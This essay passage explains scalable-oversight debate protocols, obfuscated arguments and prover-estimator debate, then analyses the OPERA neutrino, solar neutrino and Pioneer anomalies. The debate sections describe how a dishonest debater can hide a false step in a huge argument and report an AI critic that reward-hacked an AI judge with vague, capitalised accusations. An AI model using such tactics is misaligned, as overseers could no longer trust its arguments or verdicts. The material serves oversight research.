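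The judge can also refuse to reject a claim until a critic's signature has appeared, so that twenty vague doubts count for no more than one. She still has to count how many explanations critics have tried. If twenty critics propose twenty wrong explanations for a real effect, and each signature has a 5 percent chance of appearing anyway, at least one will appear 64 percent of the time. Choosing among twenty explanations takes $\log_2 20$, or about 4.3 bits of evidence, slightly more than the 4.2 bits that one such signature provides. Requiring the signature to appear again in a second set of fresh data would reduce the 64 percent to about 5 percent, if the chance appearances are independent. A correct explanation would still pass both tests about 81 percent of the time.

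## Debate theory and flaws that cannot be located

Under the signature rule, a critic has to predict something that others can look for. Debate, a game studied in AI safety research, has an even stricter rule. The critic must point to one false step in an argument, and a judge then checks that step. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to train AI systems whose work is too complicated for people to check. Two AI systems argue before a judge who knows less than either of them. One defends an answer, the other attacks it, and the judge's verdict decides their rewards.

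Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the example of an AI system that has written a large change to a program. The critic says that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The system traces the function step by step and gets the right value. The critic replies that one step relies on a library (ready-made code) that does not do what the system says. The system cites the library's documentation, and the critic answers that the company runs a different version. The judge can look up the version number without reading the program.

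*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes the simplest form of the debate game. The claimant writes out every step of its reasoning, and the critic must point to one step. The critic is not allowed to say only that "there is an error somewhere". The judge then checks only the step the critic chose. If that step is wrong, the critic wins, and otherwise the claimant does.

Writing out every step is impractical for a long argument, so most versions of debate proceed in rounds. The claimant supports its answer with a few subclaims, the critic picks one, and the claimant supports that one with smaller subclaims, until they reach something the judge can check. With ten subclaims in each round, ten rounds are enough to reach any one of ten billion final steps. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proved that, with perfect play, a judge with limited time can use this method to settle problems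 far too hard for it to solve alone. But their proof assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power, so the critic always knows which subclaim to pick.

### Physics puzzles with a liar

*Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes how a team at OpenAI tried debate in 2019 with people in place of the AI systems. The team took its questions from a book of short, tricky physics problems. One was whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. (It stays the same.) Two people who understood the problem debated it. One defended the right answer honestly, and the other had to defend a wrong one. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90 percent of the time after reading for at most ten minutes.

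Free-form debates did not come close, even with clever judges who spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters ignored awkward questions, pretended not to understand them, or claimed to have meant something else. The team responded with stricter rules. Debaters had to break their arguments into short claims, and the last round, about one narrow claim, decided the whole debate. A debater could also question a copy of the opponent from an earlier round that did not know what had been said since. With human debaters, a teammate who had seen only the earlier rounds played the copy. If a dishonest debater kept changing the meaning of a word, the copy's answers would then conflict with the debater's own.

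Under these rules, the judge had to assume that an argument had no flaws unless the critic could show one. This kept critics from winning by always blaming an unknown error, but it also gave dishonest claimants a new strategy of making an argument so large that nobody could find what was wrong with it.

### One false step among a thousand

Barnes and Christiano described this strategy in *Debate update* in 2020 and named it the obfuscated argument. Both debaters know the conclusion is false. The argument for it contains only a few false steps among a great many true ones, and neither debater knows which steps are false.

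Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that cryptographers made by multiplying two large primes. Nobody has published the primes. A quick test shows that the number has prime factors smaller than itself without revealing them, so both debaters know that such factors exist. The dishonest debater, as claimant, has to argue that they do not.

Any number with such factors has one no larger than its square root, so the claimant only has to deny that there is a factor in that range. It picks a number $X$ within the range and makes two claims:

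1. There is no prime factor below $X$.
2. There is no prime factor between $X$ and the square root.

Exactly one of these is false, because only the smaller of the two primes lies in the range. The claimant chooses $X$ so that, as far as either debater can tell, the prime is equally likely to be on either side. The critic must say which claim is false. If it could do this reliably, it could factor the number by repeating the process, and no known method can do that in a reasonable time. So it guesses, and is right half the time. The claimant then divides the range the critic chose, and the critic guesses again. After one wrong guess, all the remaining claims it attacks are true. The critic has about one chance in a million of guessing correctly for 20 rounds in a row, and it needs roughly a thousand rounds to reach a single number that the judge can test by division. The judge almost certainly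 finds that this number is not a factor, and the claimant wins.

Liars can build such arguments about almost anything. Suppose a debater has to defend a false claim $F$. She picks a statement $A$ that neither side knows to be true or false, and asserts both $A$ and "if $A$, then $F$". Either $A$ is false, or the second assertion is false because it leads from a truth to a falsehood, so exactly one of the two is false and nobody knows which. She can defend each of them with another unknown statement, and after ten rounds she has 1,024 claims, of which 1,023 are true. A judge would notice an irrelevant statement, such as one about the number of sand grains on a beach, so a skilled liar chooses one that seems to bear on the question.

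Barnes and Christiano found that they could construct obfuscated arguments for every physics question they had been studying. The honest arguments were also long, which added to the difficulty. One already contained about 30 claims with less than half of it written out. The debaters' largest disagreement about any of its final claims was between 96 percent and nearly 100 percent confidence, and few laypeople could say which was right.

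### Honest and dishonest critics use the same words

The critic in the RSA-2048 debate can truthfully say, "I don't know which of these claims is wrong, but one of them must be." If the debaters swap roles, the honest one argues as claimant that the number does have factors. It says that a certain lemma is true and implies that the quick test can be trusted. The dishonest critic can then falsely give the same reply.

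Checking a few steps does not help the judge much. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one is false, a judge who checks 20 at random will miss it 98 percent of the time. In a sound argument all 20 will be correct, so finding no error is only very weak evidence that the argument is sound. If she rewards critics for saying that there is a flaw somewhere, dishonest critics can defeat any long argument, however sound. But if she never does, dishonest claimants can win with any flawed argument that is long enough.

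Barnes and Christiano do not think RSA-2048 itself would cause trouble, because an honest debater could probably explain that finding a mistake in the proof of the test is much easier than factoring the number, so if nobody finds one, the proof is probably sound. They could not see how to make the same case to a judge for their physics arguments. A physicist may sense that an argument sets up the problem in a suspicious way, but that sense comes from years of solving such problems and is hard to break into steps.

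AI critics will probably make vague accusations too if the judge rewards them. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, by Brown-Cohen and Kenton at Google DeepMind, describes a critic trained to persuade an AI judge that solutions to mathematics problems were wrong. The critic pointed to specific mistakes when there were some, but it also wrote in capital letters and insisted that solutions contained a "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw". The researchers had to limit the length of its visible criticism because, without a limit, the critic fooled the judge and accuracy collapsed.

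### Asking the critic for odds

Brown-Cohen and colleagues let the critic report that it cannot locate the flaw, as long as it states its doubts as probabilities. In their game, prover-estimator debate, the claimant is a prover named Alice and the critic is an estimator named Bob. Alice makes a claim, and Bob estimates the probability that it is true. Each round then goes as follows.

1. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into subclaims.
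2. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they go together. He may say, for example, that each is probably true but that exactly one is false.
3. Bob's new figures imply some probability for the current claim. If it differs from his earlier figure in the direction Alice predicted, she gains the difference, and if it differs in the other direction, she loses it.
4. Alice picks one subclaim for the next round.

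In the last round the human judge decides whether the remaining claim is true, and the verdict takes the place of Bob's new figures. Write $\hat p$ for Bob's earlier probability and $v$ for the new one (or the verdict, as 1 or 0). Let $a$ be $+1$ if Alice said "too low", $-1$ if she said "too high" and 0 if she said "about right". Her average reward for the round is

$$w\,a\,(v-\hat p),$$

and Bob loses whatever she gains. The weight $w$ is 1 in the last round and smaller by a factor of $\rho$ in each earlier one, so being caught late costs Bob more than he could have gained before. Alice also receives a small starting reward of $1/\rho^{d+1}$, multiplied by the probability Bob gave to her answer, where $d$ is the number of times she breaks up a claim.

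Suppose Alice breaks her argument up only once, into 100 steps that must all be true, and one is false. Neither she nor Bob knows which. Bob says that exactly one step is false, so he gives the whole claim a probability of zero and each step 99 percent. Alice has to pick a step and say whether his 99 percent is too low or too high. If she says too low, she gains 0.01 in the 99 cases out of 100 where the step is true and loses 0.99 in the one where it is false, so her average gain is zero. It is also zero if she says too high. In ordinary debate, Bob would have had to name the false step, and would have lost 99 times in 100.

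The burden of being specific has moved from the critic, Bob, to the claimant, Alice. Bob only has to spread his doubt sensibly over the steps, while Alice has to say which of his probabilities is wrong and in which direction, so Bob wins if neither of them can find the flaw.

### What the proof guarantees

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two things about this game. The first is completeness, which means that an honest Alice can do well. If she can answer every subclaim correctly and her argument is stable, as defined below, she earns at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$ on average, whatever Bob does.

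The other is soundness, which means that lying does not pay. For any strategy Alice adopts, there is a Bob who can hold her average reward to

$$\frac{P(\text{Alice's answer is correct})}{\rho^{d+1}}+\eta,$$

where $\eta$ is a margin that Bob can shrink by doing more computation. An Alice who is right about 70 percent of questions gets roughly 70 percent of what an honest one could get, so training that raises her reward should make her answers more accurate. Soundness holds even when her arguments are unstable or obfuscated. It is a statement about averages, though, and she may still get away with a lie on a particular question.

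The proof constructs Bob's probabilities by repeated correction. Whenever Alice could exploit a pattern in his errors, the construction adjusts his probabilities to remove it, and after a limited number of corrections no exploitable pattern remains. Nobody could carry out this procedure, because each correction uses the true answers. The proof shows only that a suitable Bob exists and how large he needs to be. The bound on his size includes a factor of $2^{3q}$, where $q$ is the number of subclaims in a round. For ten subclaims that factor is about a billion, so Alice would have to split her claims into only a few subclaims per round.

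Stability limits how much small doubts about the subclaims can add up. An argument is $\rho$-stable if moving each subclaim's probability from its true value by at most $\epsilon$ changes the main claim's probability by at most $\rho\epsilon$.

The 100-step argument shows why an honest Alice needs this. Suppose that all 100 steps are true and that $\rho$ is set at 4. A dishonest Bob can say what the honest one said, that the claim is false and each step is 99 percent likely. Alice picks any step, says "too low" and gains 0.01, which Bob loses. If he had admitted that she was right, he would have owed her the starting reward of $1/4^2$, or 0.0625, so he does better by lying.

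Bob cannot do this to a sturdier argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the example of a drug that two-thirds of published studies support. Suppose 40 of 60 studies are sound and favourable, and Alice claims that most of the 60 support the drug. To deny this, Bob has to say that at least 10 of the 40 are wrong, which means giving at least one of the 40 a 75 percent chance or less of being right. Alice picks that study and gains at least 0.25, four times what the lie saved him.

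The definition of stability has changed since the first version of the paper in 2025, whose main theorem contained an error that three of the paper's authors later found and corrected. That version defined stability by conditional probabilities, meaning the probability of each subclaim given the truth of others. The July 2026 version uses the probability of each subclaim on its own. The two definitions can give very different results. If Bob says that exactly one of 100 true steps is false, he is off by only one percentage point on each step taken alone. But given that the other 99 steps are true, he has to say that the last one is certainly false.

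### Correct arguments that lose

Under the new rule, some correct arguments lose. A mathematical proof fails if any step is wrong, so it is about as unstable as an argument can be. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical subclaims in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and keep prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, consider these losses acceptable for safety because the method leaves an unstable question unanswered instead of giving a false answer. They add that the method would not be very useful if most important questions were unstable.

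Beth Barnes objected that this was the original problem. In a comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen and Irving's (2025) plain account of the method, she praised the mathematics but did not think it solved the examples from 2020. She said the difficulty had always been telling sound complicated arguments from flawed ones, since a method can easily be safe from obfuscated arguments by ignoring every argument that might be one. Irving agreed that the result should not much change anyone's view of how serious the problem is for methods that break questions into parts, and hoped for more experiments with people. His colleague Jacob Pfau thought the result should change the views of most people who knew about the problem.

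Barnes seems to be right about the examples, since the honest physics arguments were long chains of reasoning that one error could invalidate. But Barnes also acknowledged that the honest debaters might have found sturdier arguments if they had looked for independent lines of evidence. Neither side knows how often such arguments exist.

A cleverer set of rules is unlikely to remove this drawback. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a simpler game for the same class of problems. Alice lists her subclaims and says which are true. Bob wins at once if he can show that her conclusion is too sensitive to small errors. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, with odds that he calculates from the structure of the argument, and the debate continues there. If Alice says that two-thirds of the papers in a field support her claim when most do not, at least a quarter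 of the papers she cites must not support it, so Bob has at least one chance in four of picking one of those. If she cites 50 papers out of 99, a single wrong citation would overturn her majority, so Bob objects that her conclusion is too sensitive.

With a sensitivity of 4 and three rounds, he has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a lie in each debate, and 300 repetitions would catch it with about 99 percent probability. This guarantee holds for every question separately, unlike the one for prover-estimator debate. The same paper proves that no method can do substantially better if it can use human judgement only by asking questions and receiving answers. In that setting, whatever the rules, the work needed to check an argument grows with the argument's sensitivity.

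This lets a critic who cannot find the flaw make a definite objection, such as "Your conclusion fails if any one of these 50 papers is wrong." A judge can verify that claim without knowing whether any of the papers is wrong.

So far there is little evidence that AI systems learn to play these games as the theory predicts. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained two copies of a small language model (one billion parameters) as prover and estimator on questions about long passages. The models settled into strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed nothing, and honest play did not emerge. Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the theory and the way such models learn. But even before training, their estimator sometimes failed to produce a valid probability, so the experiment is weak evidence about stronger models.

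### From arguments to experiments

Debate is a method for checking arguments, but an anomaly is at first only an observation. Barnes and colleagues stopped using a puzzle about slinkies because videos clearly showed what the spring did, but nobody on the team could explain it. They did not expect debate to work for a debater whose whole case is "I don't know why, but I have seen it happen".

An argument that an anomaly is real is usually delicate, because every auxiliary assumption has to be true. If there are 100 possible faults, a critic can assign each a 1 percent probability, claim that one of them occurred, and lose almost nothing when the claimant rules out any particular one. A claimant defending a real effect that only one apparatus has detected would probably lose in prover-estimator debate, as they would under Bernal and Peacock's rule that a single experiment provides no information.

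Repeating the experiment can strengthen the argument. Suppose nine laboratories with different equipment look for the effect and all nine see it. A critic who denies that most of them are right has to say that at least five are wrong, and so must give at least one of the nine results a probability of 4/9 or less. If that result is sound, the claimant gains at least 0.56 by picking it. This works only if the laboratories' errors are independent, and they may not be. Around 1940, several measurements of the speed of light agreed with one another but were all too low. Brown-Cohen and Irving leave open whether human judges can tell when pieces of evidence are independent.

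A replication, unlike a debate, can also test for many faults at once, including faults nobody has thought of. An experimenter who replaces the clock tests for every fault in the old one, whereas the judge of an argument checks it one step at a time.

Other parts of the theory fit experiments badly. In a debate, the subclaims together have to settle the main claim, so an experimenter's list of subclaims always has to end with "nothing else went wrong". Breaking up that entry produces a few more named faults and another "nothing else went wrong". The critic can give "something else" a probability of 30 percent, and the claimant can reply that this is too high, but they never reach a last round in which a judge can check directly who is right. Surveys like Bailey's suggest a reasonable starting probability, and an independent replication comes closest to settling the dispute.

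Irving also pointed out, in reply to a reader's question, that the critic has to know what the claimant knows. In the theory they can be two copies of the same model, but in a laboratory the claimant built the apparatus. An experimenter who has noticed a loose connector and hidden it knows that the rest of the equipment is sound, and can benefit whenever the critic honestly doubts another part. The critic would need at least the logbooks and access to the equipment.

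*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* suggests a further test that laboratories could borrow. The critic gives the claimant a problem like the disputed one, with a secretly planted solution. If the claimant can solve it, problems of that kind are probably not too hard to solve. In an experiment, someone could secretly lengthen a cable and see whether the claimant's checks reveal it. If the checks catch 19 out of 20 planted faults and rarely raise false alarms, a clean result reduces the odds of a fault of that kind by a factor of nearly 20.

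## Three physics anomalies: faster-than-light neutrinos, missing solar neutrinos and the Pioneer spacecraft

For about three years, an accidental fault made an optical fibre at the Gran Sasso laboratory in Italy delay its signals as if it were 15 metres longer. Unaware of the fault, physicists who relied on the fibre reported in 2011 that neutrinos seemed to travel faster than light. Most of their colleagues correctly suspected an error but could not say where it was. Physicists had once been just as suspicious of an experiment in a South Dakota gold mine that found fewer neutrinos from the Sun than expected, but that measurement was sound. A third anomaly, a tiny pull on the two Pioneer spacecraft, seems to have had an ordinary cause that critics named early but could not confirm for years.

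To compare the three cases, suppose a judge had applied the signature rule, giving a critic 1 point for each predicted signature that appeared and subtracting 1/4 point for each that did not.

### Sixty nanoseconds early

Neutrinos are very light, uncharged particles that pass through rock almost unhindered. CERN sent a beam of them 730 km through the Earth's crust to OPERA, a detector under the Gran Sasso mountain built mainly to detect neutrinos changing from one type to another. The OPERA team also timed them. Satellite signals linked the clocks at the two ends, and surveyors had measured the distance to within 20 cm. Each pulse of protons that produced the neutrinos lasted 10,500 ns, and the team couldn't tell when during the pulse a given neutrino was produced. Instead, they compared the distribution of about 16,000 arrival times with the recorded shape of the pulses and calculated the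 time shift that best matched the two.

Adam, Agafonova and colleagues (2011), in *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector*, reported that the neutrinos arrived 60.7 ns sooner than light would have. The statistical uncertainty was 6.9 ns and the systematic uncertainty 7.4 ns, which made it a 6-sigma result. The team had spent months looking for an instrumental cause. They offered no theory, and they raised the catch-all explanation themselves, writing that they would go on looking for "possible still unknown systematic effects".

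Other physicists felt much the same. CERN's *OPERA experiment reports anomaly in flight time of neutrinos* (2012) collects the laboratory's statements over nine months. In the last statement, CERN's research director, Sergio Bertolucci, says of the finding that neutrinos do not travel faster than light that "it is what we all expected deep down".

They had good grounds for expecting it. In 1987, neutrinos from an exploding star reached the Earth so close in time to its light that their speed could differ from light's by at most two parts in a billion. OPERA's excess was more than 10,000 times as large. The star's neutrinos had far less energy than OPERA's, so a defender could suppose that the effect grew with energy. But Andrew Cohen and Sheldon Glashow calculated that a neutrino travelling faster than light should lose energy by emitting pairs of electrons and positrons. According to *Challenges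 Confronting Superluminal Neutrino Models* (2011), their calculation implied that neutrinos would probably reach Gran Sasso with less than 12.5 GeV. *A Resolution to Cherenkov-like Radiation of OPERA Neutrinos* (2011) notes that OPERA was detecting neutrinos with an average of 17.5 GeV, and some with as much as 50 GeV. ICARUS, a neighbouring detector, searched for the pairs directly and found none, as *A search for the analogue to Cherenkov radiation by high energy neutrinos* (2011) reports.

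Cohen and Glashow had worked out a signature that faster-than-light neutrinos should leave, and it was missing. Its absence was strong evidence against such neutrinos but did not indicate what was wrong with the apparatus. *Challenges Confronting Superluminal Neutrino Models* rightly notes that a theoretical argument can rule out a model but cannot disprove an experiment. A judge could have used Cohen and Glashow's argument to reject the claim without rewarding anyone for an explanation. The forecast rule would have given a small reward. If 10 percent of anomalies survive, a critic that gave this one a 0.1 percent chance of surviving would have earned 0.01.

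### Named causes that were wrong

Within weeks, other critics proposed causes. Contaldi (2011), in *The OPERA neutrino velocity result and the synchronisation of clocks*, assumed that the team had calibrated its clocks by carrying an atomic clock from CERN to Gran Sasso. Clocks run at slightly different rates at different heights in Earth's gravity. If the journey took 12 hours and the clock then sat at Gran Sasso for four days, it would be off by about 30 ns. Contaldi had made up these durations for illustration, but still concluded that OPERA's result was "not only unsurprising but should be expected". *Three errors in the article* (2011) replied that nobody had carried a clock for this purpose. The clocks at both sites kept resynchronising with satellites, and the proper correction was far too small for OPERA to detect.

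*Measuring Time of Flight Using Satellite-Based Clocks* (2011) argued that the satellites' motion could account for 32 ns in the worst case. *Common-View Mode Synchronization as a source of error* (2011) corrected that calculation and got approximately 60 ns, but its author already knew what figure would explain the anomaly. This explanation fitted the anomaly better than any other that outsiders proposed, and it was also wrong.

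Dado and Dar (2011) were more careful. In *Possible Origin Of The Neutrino Speed Anomaly Reported By OPERA*, they argued that the graphite target the protons hit heated up and thinned out during each pulse, so later protons produced fewer neutrinos and the average neutrino set out earlier than the OPERA team assumed. They predicted that if CERN sent pulses only a few nanoseconds long, the target would have no time to change and the neutrinos would arrive at the speed of light.

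CERN sent 3 ns pulses in late October and early November 2011. OPERA detected 20 neutrinos from them and could match each one to its pulse, and the neutrinos still arrived early. Dado and Dar's explanation was wrong, but they had made it testable. The OPERA team also calculated that heating lowered the target's density by only 0.3 percent.

The short pulses ruled out much more than this one theory. *A simple explanation of OPERA results without strange physics* (2011) attributed the result to changes in the neutrinos at the beginning and end of each long pulse. It suggested testing whether the shift stayed the same over a different distance, which would have required another detector somewhere else. The short pulses made that test unnecessary because neutrinos no longer had to be matched to long pulses, which removed any error in the matching, including errors nobody had thought of. A critic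 who had said only that they suspected the matching, without naming a specific error, would have suggested a very good experiment.

### The connector and the clock

The OPERA team found the right explanation. When the beam stopped for the winter, they began to re-measure the delays in their timing system. A satellite receiver on the surface sent a time signal down 8.3 km of optical fibre to the detector's master clock. The signal had taken 40,996 ns to get there in 2006 and 2007, but it took 73.2 ns longer in December 2011.

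By mid-February they had traced the difference to a connector that was not screwed in properly. Less light got through, so the slow electronics at the far end took longer to register each pulse. The master clock therefore started late and stamped every event about 73 ns too early, which made the neutrinos seem faster than they were. Once the team reconnected the fibre, the delay returned to 40,994 ns.

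They also found that the master clock's oscillator ran fast by 0.124 parts per million, which put it 74 ns ahead by the end of each 0.6-second cycle between resets. This made events look late, while the connector fault made them look early. In the revised version of their paper, Adam and colleagues corrected for both faults and found the neutrinos early by 6.5 ns, down from 57.8 ns in November, with a statistical uncertainty of 7.4 ns and a systematic one of about 8 ns. The total correction of 51 ns is smaller than the connector's 73 ns, which suggests that the oscillator had offset roughly 22 ns of the connector's effect.

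So if a critic had found only the oscillator fault, correcting it would have increased the anomaly to about 80 ns and made the claim look stronger. A judge who rewards critics only for shrinking anomalies gives them a reason to keep quiet about half the faults they find.

### Muons through the mountain

A connector that was loose in December 2011 might have been knocked loose only the week before, long after 2009, when the team began collecting the neutrinos in its analysis. To find out, the team needed a record of how OPERA's clock had behaved in earlier years, and another experiment happened to have one.

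LVD is a detector about 160 metres from OPERA, built to observe neutrinos from collapsing stars. Both detectors also register muons, charged particles that cosmic rays produce in the atmosphere. Rock blocks most muons travelling sideways, but the mountain is thinner towards the town of Teramo. About once every four days, a muon from that direction crosses OPERA and then LVD. Each detector records when the muon arrives, so the two times can be compared without involving CERN, the beam or the 730 km path.

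A loose connector would have made OPERA's time stamps 73 ns too early, so the muons would have seemed to take 73 ns longer to reach LVD, but only while the fault lasted. Agafonova, Antonioli and colleagues (2012), in *Determination of a time-shift in the OPERA set-up*, found 306 of these muons between August 2007 and March 2012. The average gap between the two stamps was 577 ns in late 2007, 669 ns in the last months of 2008, and 669, 670 and 667 ns in the next three years. In early 2012 it was back down to 567 ns, though that average came from only nine muons. They estimated the shift at 73 ± 9 ns, 8 sigma from zero. They also used the muons to measure the drift caused by the fast oscillator and got 114 ± 14 ns per second, compared with 124 ns per second from a direct measurement.

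The 23 muons from May to August 2008 had an average gap of 628 ns, which is between the two levels, but Agafonova and colleagues counted them with the unaffected months. Leaving them out raises the shift to about 92 ns, which matches the connector fault less closely. The fault may have begun during that summer. With or without those muons, the shift is unmistakable and covers the years of the neutrino data.

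ICARUS had its own timing system and had detected seven neutrinos from the short pulses. Antonello, Aprili and colleagues (2012) reported in *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the ICARUS detector* that these neutrinos travelled no faster than light. This should also have ruled out any explanation based on the beam or the Earth's motion, since ICARUS used the same beam and was in the same mountain. *Are OPERA neutrinos faster than light because of non-inertial reference frames?* (2012) had offered one such explanation, predicting that the neutrinos would arrive about 50 ns late at another time of year. By June 2012, four experiments at Gran Sasso, including OPERA, had measured neutrino speeds consistent with the speed of light.

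The table lists the rewards for the main explanations under two rules. The first gives a reward of 1 for naming a cause with a direction and size, and the second is the signature rule.

| When | Explanation | Claimed effect | Paid for being specific | Paid for a signature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2011 | Some unknown error | Not stated | 0 | 0 |
| September 2011 | A travelling clock (Contaldi) | About 30 ns | 1 | 0 |
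| October 2011 | Moving satellites | Up to 32 ns | 1 | 0 |
| October 2011 | A heated target (Dado and Dar) | Comparable to 60 ns | 1 | −1/4 |
| November 2011 | Clocks set to follow the satellites | About 60 ns | 1 | 0 |
| February 2012 | A loose fibre | 73 ns | 1 | 1 |

A judge who rewarded specificity alone would have rewarded four wrong explanations before the right one. The signature rule does much better, but it gives no reward to the many physicists who correctly suspected an error, and it penalizes the only outsiders in the table who offered a proper test.

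In *Denouement*, written that April, the physicist Strassler (2012) applauds the detective work but asks why the team had not made these checks, which do not seem especially subtle, before announcing its result. A critic might have prompted them. The team had last measured the fibre's delay in 2007, two years before it recorded the first neutrinos in the analysis. Anyone who knew those dates could have asked for a new measurement of every delay that old, without thinking of connectors. To earn a reward under the signature rule, the critic could have bet that at least one of the delays had changed by more than, say, 20 ns. That bet covers many possible faults, but a few days' work with a spare fibre could have shown it was wrong.

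### Too few neutrinos from the Sun

The Sun produces neutrinos as it fuses hydrogen. In the 1960s the chemist Raymond Davis set out to count them using a tank of 100,000 gallons of cleaning fluid, nearly a mile underground in the Homestake gold mine. More than $10^{21}$ solar neutrinos passed through the tank every day, but typically only one turned a chlorine atom in the fluid into a radioactive form of argon (Haxton, 2021, *Solar neutrinos and the primordial Sun*). Every month or two Davis flushed out the argon and counted the few atoms as they decayed.

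Davis's first result, in 1968, was an upper limit of about a third of the predicted rate. The detector ran for decades and the result hardly changed. *Essential Solar Neutrinos* gives the final rate, from 108 extractions between 1970 and 1994, as 2.56 ± 0.23 solar neutrino units, against a prediction of 7.6 with an uncertainty of a little over 1. Davis was finding about one neutrino every two days, when the model predicted three in that time.

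Davis's experiment depended on retrieving a few dozen atoms from 600 tons of liquid, so it was easy to suspect that some were being lost. According to *Neutrino-Flux Variability, Nuclear-Decay Variability, and Their Apparent Relationship* (2022), it took a few years for people to accept the discrepancy as real. *The Evolution of Neutrino Astronomy* lists the checks that Davis's team ran. The team recovered carrier material that it had added to the tank, used neutron sources to make the same kind of argon inside the tank, and ran a further test with radioactive chlorine. If argon that the team had put in the tank came out again, the extraction was not losing much of it, so these checks could count against a loss even when nobody had specified how it might happen.

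Attention then moved to the Sun, as *Solar Neutrino Spectroscopy* (2017) recounts. Davis's detector was sensitive mainly to neutrinos from one rare fusion reaction, whose rate depends extremely steeply on temperature. *Neutrino Astrophysics* (2012) gives the number of these neutrinos as roughly proportional to the 22nd power of the temperature at the Sun's core. If the core is 5 percent cooler than the solar model assumes, the rate falls to

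$$0.95^{22}\approx 0.32$$

of the prediction, which is almost exactly what Davis saw.

This was a good mundane explanation. It had a cause, a direction and a size, and a 5 percent error about the Sun's core seems understandable. But the 5 percent was calculated from the neutrino shortfall it was meant to explain. If Davis had found half the expected neutrinos, the same argument would have implied that the core was about 3 percent cooler than predicted.

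In 1969 Vladimir Gribov and Bruno Pontecorvo also supported the claimant's side by suggesting that neutrinos changed on their way from the Sun into a state that was harder to detect. So by the end of the 1960s physicists could reject the detector's results, the solar model, or the assumption that neutrinos don't change. This was exactly Duhem's problem, and for two decades the only data came from Davis's tank. According to *The Evolution of Neutrino Astronomy*, it was clear to everyone by 1978 that the subject had reached an impasse and needed a new experiment.

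The Japanese detector Kamiokande eventually confirmed the shortage. It detected flashes of light in a tank of water, so its count didn't depend on recovering argon, as Davis's did. A critic who blamed Davis's chemistry would have expected Kamiokande to find the full number of neutrinos. Its result didn't answer critics who blamed the solar model, because both experiments compared their counts with the same kind of prediction. Replicating a measurement doesn't test the theory behind the prediction, so the solar model needed a separate check. *Radiochemical solar neutrino experiments* describes how Sylvaine Turck-Chièze and colleagues built their own solar model, which confirmed the original one, although two models can still share a mistake.

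The Sudbury Neutrino Observatory (SNO), 2 km underground in Canada, could separate the two remaining explanations without relying on any model of the Sun. Neutrinos come in three types, named after the electron, the muon and the tau, and the Sun makes essentially only the electron type. SNO's 1,000 tonnes of heavy water let it count neutrinos through two reactions, one that responds only to electron neutrinos and another that responds equally to all three types. A cooler solar core would lower both counts by the same factor, while neutrinos changing type would lower only the first. *Neutrino Observations from the Sudbury Neutrino Observatory* called a difference between the reactions "smoking gun" evidence before the team had its result from the second one, and *Latest News from SNO* gives the same reasoning.

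Ahmad, Allen and colleagues published the comparison in 2002 in *Direct Evidence for Neutrino Flavor Transformation from Neutral-Current Interactions*. The two counts differed, and *Review of Solar Neutrino Experiments* puts the evidence that neutrinos had changed type at 5.3 sigma. McDonald reports in *Sudbury Neutrino Observatory Results* that the total also agreed well with the solar model. Davis's measurement and the astrophysicists' prediction had both been right. Davis shared the Nobel Prize in 2002.

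Under the signature rule, critics who blamed the chemistry would each have lost 1/4. So would those who blamed a cool Sun, but only after more than thirty years. Critics who said "some error" would have neither lost nor received anything.

The solar neutrino prediction failed because it assumed that neutrinos do not change type, and finding out that they do was a discovery about nature. A critic could still say that the catch-all was true, because one of the assumptions behind the prediction was false. The judge therefore has to decide in advance which assumptions count as part of the experiment and which as part of the theory under test. Otherwise "something you assumed was wrong" describes every anomaly, including those that reveal something new about nature.

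### A push from waste heat

Pioneer 10 and Pioneer 11 launched in 1972 and 1973 to visit the outer planets, then kept going. Engineers tracked their speed through the Doppler shift of their radio signals, which changes as a craft speeds up or slows down. After the engineers allowed for every force they knew of, a small, steady drift remained. Anderson, Lau and colleagues, in *Search for a Standard Explanation of the Pioneer Anomaly*, interpreted it as an acceleration towards the Sun of $(8.74\pm1.33)\times10^{-8}$ cm/s². That is about eleven billion times weaker than gravity at the Earth's surface, but over a year it would displace a spacecraft by more than 400 km.

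The Pioneer anomaly attracted some speculative physics. The works that *Modelling the reflective thermal contribution to the acceleration of the Pioneer spacecraft* (2011) cites include a theory of gravity with two metrics on a "brane", a modified theory of gravity by John Moffat, and a study of whether the pull could come from the Kuiper Belt, the icy bodies beyond Neptune. Le Verrier had similarly explained irregularities in planetary orbits by the pull of undiscovered planets. The 2011 paper also cites Louis Scheffer's *Conventional forces can explain the anomalous acceleration of Pioneer 10*.

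Anderson and colleagues were cautious themselves and called systematic effects generated on board the prime candidates. The leading one was heat. Thermal radiation carries momentum, so a craft that radiates more heat in one direction gets a slight push in the other. If $P$ is the excess power radiated one way, $m$ the mass of the craft and $c$ the speed of light, the acceleration is

$$a=\frac{P}{mc}.$$

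For a craft of about 250 kg, radiating some 65 watts more heat away from the Sun than towards it would be enough to cause the anomaly, and the plutonium generators that powered each Pioneer gave off more than 2,000 watts. The dish antenna pointed back towards the Earth with the rest of the craft behind it, so more heat could plausibly have escaped away from the Sun.

The size and direction were therefore about right, but critics had known both before they started. The useful prediction was about time. Plutonium decays with a half-life of 87.74 years, so the push should weaken. Over 30 years the available heat falls by

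$$1-2^{-30/87.74}\approx 21\%.$$

*A Route to Understanding of the Pioneer Anomaly* (2005) gave this figure and said that such a decline would be the strongest support for a thermal origin. We would have no particular reason to expect an anomaly caused by a new law of gravity to follow the half-life of plutonium.

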